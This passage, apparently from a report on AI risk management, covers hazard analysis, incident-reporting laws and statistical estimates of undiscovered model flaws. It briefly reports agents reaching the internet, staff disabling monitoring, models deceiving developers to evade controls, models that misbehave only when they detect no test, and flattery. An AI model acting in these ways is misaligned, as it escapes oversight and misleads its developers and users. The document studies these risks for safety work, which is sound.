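| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Staff switch off monitoring before the agent has finished |

The first row resembles what OpenAI's staff did after their alert in June 2026. An analyst who had filled in that row beforehand would have asked why staff might do this. Possible reasons are that they believe the environment is sealed, or that the alert goes to someone without the authority to stop the test. The example is much easier to write now than it would have been before the alert.

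STPA is well suited to failures in which every part works as its designers intended. In the mousepox experiment, a diagram of the committees' responsibilities would have shown that nobody was in charge of addressing misuse. The method also gives analysts a finite list of questions, so they can tell when they have covered them all.

The method works less well inside the AI model. Analysts can draw training as an instruction and ask what happens if the examples are bad, but they could not learn from the diagram that insecure code could make a model hostile on other subjects. They can also leave out something important. A processor diagram without the cache, for example, would not have led anyone to Spectre. Analysts also have little experience to draw on, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that such engineering methods have had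 comparatively limited use on the most advanced AI.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe unsafe situations in their own words, whether or not anyone was harmed. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. People don't have to fit the event into a legal category, so the system can record a kind of danger that nobody has named.

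AI companies could have used something similar in 2026. An OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet in about late May. If it had filed a confidential report, Anthropic might have searched its own records almost two months sooner.

The new AI laws require much less than this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The term covers deaths or injuries that result from tampering with a model or losing control of it, and harm from a catastrophe. To count as a catastrophe, a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed routes, such as help with biological weapons. The term also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

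The clause on deception is the only one that clearly covers a warning sign before any harm. The break-ins of July 2026 would arguably not have counted, since nobody was hurt and the agents were not necessarily deceiving their developers. Delusions that develop separately in thousands of users would not count either, because there is no single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but its definition largely follows California's.

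The EU's AI Act covers new kinds of failure more readily because it defines a serious incident by its result, such as death, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights. Any cause counts, even an indirect one. A psychotic episode that a chatbot contributed to could therefore qualify, though the chatbot's contribution would be difficult to show. The harm must have happened, so near misses do not count.

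A voluntary reporting system like aviation's would fill this gap, but it has weaknesses. Nobody knows how many events go unreported, so the number of reports doesn't reliably show how common a problem is. People also report only what strikes them as wrong, and a user who is losing touch with reality, unlike a pilot who nearly hits a mountain, may think all is well.

### Scanning with AI

AI can read far more reports and transcripts than people can. In *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025) consider where AI would help at each stage of a scan. They see little role for it in setting a scan's purpose, which depends on people's values, and a larger one in searching sources and detecting anomalies. They want people to check the results throughout.

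In April 2024, they also asked Microsoft's Copilot which weak signals might give early warning of an outbreak. It listed fever cases in emergency departments, social media posts, mosquito activity and bird deaths. When they asked about signs that a disease would spread beyond the first outbreak, it gave practically the same answer. Current models are much better, but the answer shows that a chatbot asked for unfamiliar dangers may return the standard list.

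Neither of the two AI-assisted submissions to the 2026 conservation scan made the final list. This evidence is more recent but very weak, because the scan had 15 places for 88 issues, and two average submissions would both have missed the list about 69% of the time.

AI may be more useful for sorting failures that have already happened. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, used a model to describe what had gone wrong in real sessions with coding agents, then grouped similar descriptions. They found 538 types of failure without having to list any beforehand. But they examined only the 1,033 sessions, out of about 5,000, that an AI judge had already given low marks for success. This left out sessions in which an agent completed its task but did damage along the way.

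### Estimating what is still unseen

Even a good search will miss some flaws. Two simple calculations that ecologists use when counting animals give a rough idea of how many.

Suppose that two teams test the same model independently. One finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 6 of these are the same. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it found 30% of all the flaws, then its 15 are 30% of the total:

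20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Together the teams have found 29 different flaws (20 + 15 − 6), so about 21 remain.

The estimate changes greatly with the number of flaws that both teams find. With 3 in common the total would be 100, and with 9 it would be 33. The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same flaw. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that a flaw found by one team is no more or less likely to be found by the other. AI testers read the same papers and often use the same auditing agents, so they tend to find the same flaws. They can also miss the same ones, just as two teams of processor designers in 2010 would both have missed the Spectre vulnerability. If a model has 40 flaws that both teams could find and 60 that neither could, the estimate will be near 40.

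The second calculation estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new type. Alan Turing devised it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a company has recorded 200 incidents, and 30 of them are the only example of their type. The Good–Turing estimate is then:

30 / 200 = 15%

If each of the 200 incidents is set aside in turn and treated as the next one to arrive, 30 would look new because no other incident shares their type.

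Marcel Böhme applied this idea to software in *STADS* (2018). A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether the program fails. Böhme treated the program's different behaviours as species and each input as a sighting. The Good–Turing estimate then gives the chance that the next input will reveal something new. If no error has appeared, it also gives an upper limit on the remaining risk, though only for errors that the fuzzer can reach.

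The estimate assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones, which is reasonable for a simple fuzzer that keeps generating inputs in the same way but much less reasonable for AI. Li and colleagues point out that software testers usually try to cover all possible inputs, while an AI developer needs to know what will happen in actual use. Red teamers choose prompts that they expect to cause trouble, so their failures are not a random sample of what users will meet. Li and colleagues can correct for this by weighting each test, but only if the developer knows how much more common each task is in testing than in use. Nobody has that information for next year's users or for attackers who are still inventing their methods.

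A worse problem arises if a model can detect tests and misbehaves only when it detects none. The failure then never enters the sample, and more testing will lower the estimated risk without lowering the actual risk. Someone also has to recognise the failure. Li and colleagues' method can use a cheap AI judge for most cases, but its guarantee requires that every real failure has some chance of a reliable check. A test that treated users' approval as success would not have counted flattery as a failure.

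Even if all the assumptions hold, an estimate from a small sample is very uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a formula that bounds the estimate's error. With 200 incidents, the bound at 95% confidence is about 36 percentage points, so the true figure behind the 15% estimate could be anywhere from zero to 51%. With 10,000 incidents, the bound falls to about 5 points. These bounds are for the worst case, and the error will usually be much smaller.

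Li and colleagues use a different method, which lets a developer check the result after every test and stop once the rate of new types of failure is low enough. On the coding sessions, they needed about 3,000 tests on average to show that fewer than one session in ten would produce a new type of failure. This gives only modest assurance for a product with millions of users. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million sessions in a row without a new type of failure. At that rate, 800 million sessions a week could still produce up to 800 new failures.

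The result also doesn't show how bad the next new failure will be, because a misspelt file name and a deleted database each count as one failure. Both estimates are therefore more useful as warnings than as reassurance. If two teams find mostly different failures, or new types of failure keep appearing, the developer has good reason to keep testing. A low estimate could mean that the testers have found nearly everything or that they have all been looking in the same place.
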